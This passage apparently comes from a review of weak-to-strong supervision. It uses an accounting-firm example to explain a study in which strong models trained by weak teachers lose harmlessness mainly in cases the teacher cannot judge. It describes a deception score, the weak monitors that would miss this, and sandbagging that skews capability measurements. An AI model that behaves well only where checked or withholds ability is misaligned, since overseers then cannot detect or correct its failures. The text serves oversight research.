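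Routing seems the least sensitive to the gap in ability between the weak and strong models. Routers did about as well with a tiny embedding model as with a large one, probably because telling a tax law question from a chemistry question takes little ability. Orchestrators need more ability because they have to write instructions for other models.

Adding intermediate models is the best-supported remedy. It helped with chess and with a problem that grows as the gap between the weak and strong models widens, but that ordinary accuracy scores don't show.

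### A model that behaves well only where someone checks

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied a strong model that a weak model had taught to prefer harmless replies, while a second source of training gave it a conflicting goal. They asked whether the strong model's behaviour would get worse in cases the weak model understood, where a supervisor could notice, or in cases the weak model didn't understand.

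In the accounting firm, the small model might teach the strong one to follow the law while clients' ratings reward large refunds. The small model would detect it if the strong model became too lenient about ordinary medical costs, but not if it became too lenient only about foreign trusts.

The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune the weak model and one copy of the strong model on 4,000 pairs of replies with correct labels. A model counts as knowing a case if it gives the harmless reply a probability of at least 0.75.
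2. The weak model labels another 4,000 pairs, and a second copy of the strong model learns from those labels alone.
3. A third copy learns from the same labels and also from a conflicting goal. In one version, it gets an extra reward for harmful predictions. In the more realistic version, it also trains on 4,000 examples that favour helpful replies.
4. On 4,000 new pairs, the researchers find the cases that the second copy gets right and the third gets wrong. These are the cases lost to the conflict.

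The deception score is the share of lost cases that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't:

deception score = lost cases known only to the strong model / all lost cases

If the conflict costs 200 cases and 90 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.45.

The first tests used GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion weights. Scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher. They were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger teachers. Students usually beat their teachers in overall accuracy, so a supervisor who looked only at accuracy would have seen a success. The pattern was the same when the student learned only which reply the teacher preferred, without the teacher's probabilities, and in further tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion weights.

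Part of the rise would occur without any deception, because a stronger student knows more cases that the teacher doesn't, so even randomly scattered losses would fall among them more often. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that the deception score grew faster than the share of such cases. They conclude that stronger models are probably more inclined to deceive weaker ones.

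"Deception" is a strong word for this result, because a student could produce it without any idea of what its teacher knows. In the version with an extra reward for harmful predictions, let w be the probability that the teacher gives to the harmless reply, and α the strength of the extra reward. Once the student leans towards the harmful reply, the labels pull it up and the extra reward pulls it down. Setting the slope of the combined loss to zero shows that they balance when the student gives the harmless reply a probability of

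w / (1 + α)

The main experiments used α = 0.5. If the teacher's probability is 0.6, the balance is at 0.4, so the student can settle on the harmful reply. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, the balance is at 0.6, on the harmless side, so the student returns to the harmless reply and the extra reward stops. The dividing line is a teacher's probability of 0.75, which is also the level below which the study classes a case as unknown to the teacher. A student that only fitted its training data would therefore tend to settle on the harmful reply in those cases.

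This calculation doesn't explain the results where the student never saw the teacher's probabilities. Wrong labels don't seem to explain them either. Although a teacher makes more mistakes on cases it doesn't know, the deception scores didn't improve when Yang and colleagues kept only the teacher's correct and confident labels. They suggest that strong models may infer what their teachers know from the examples they receive. Another possibility is that the student had no training examples like the cases its teacher doubted, so its training didn't discourage it from pursuing the conflicting goal in those cases.

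Even without a conflicting goal, the students did worse in these cases than models trained on correct labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't separate deception from the effect of the teacher's mistakes. None of their experiments shows a model planning to mislead anyone. This is only mildly reassuring for a supervisor, because the harm occurs where the supervisor can't see it, whatever the cause.

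Putting an intermediate model between the teacher and the final student, Mistral-7B, consistently lowered the deception score, but much of the deception remained. The intermediate model's knowledge probably covered some cases that the original teacher's didn't.

### Which methods would reveal the problem

If the firm trained on weak labels and also used the small model to test the result, it would miss this behaviour, because the failures are in cases the small model can't judge. A single weak judge would miss them for the same reason. Debate gives a better chance of finding the failures, since the critic can have as much knowledge as the model it criticises. But it only works if the critic reports the failures it finds, and two copies of one model may share the bad behaviour.

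Routing could make the problem worse. A router's records come from checked returns, so a model that behaves well only on those would have an excellent record, and the router would send it the foreign trusts as well. Proxy-tuning changes what the strong model writes but doesn't show what the model would otherwise have done, and its effect on unfamiliar cases depends on small models that can't handle those cases either. Advice has a similar weakness if the advisor is trained only on scores from checked returns.

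A workflow is more useful if it gives the same tax return to models from different developers and compares their figures before any model sees the others' work. If the models disagree over a trust, the firm knows to take that return to a specialist, even though it doesn't know which model is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may have learned the same mistake.

A strong model that withholds ability on every task can distort the measurements themselves. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, which gives a PGR of 0.5. If that copy could have reached 95%, the true PGR is 10/35, or about 0.29. A router would treat the low score as a lack of ability and send the work elsewhere. An advisor might happen to draw the ability out, and the firm would then give the advice too much credit. Testing the model with irrelevant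 advice would help. If its score rises just as much, the ability was already there, although the model may have benefited from a second attempt.

Random checks by someone who knows more than the small model are the most direct way to catch a strong model that behaves well only where the small model can judge its work. If 2% of the strong model's returns contain this kind of failure, a specialist who checks 100 at random will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The firm should choose the returns after the model has finished them, so the model can't know which ones the specialist will read. The firm can hire such a specialist, but for a superhuman system there may be nobody who knows enough to do the checks.
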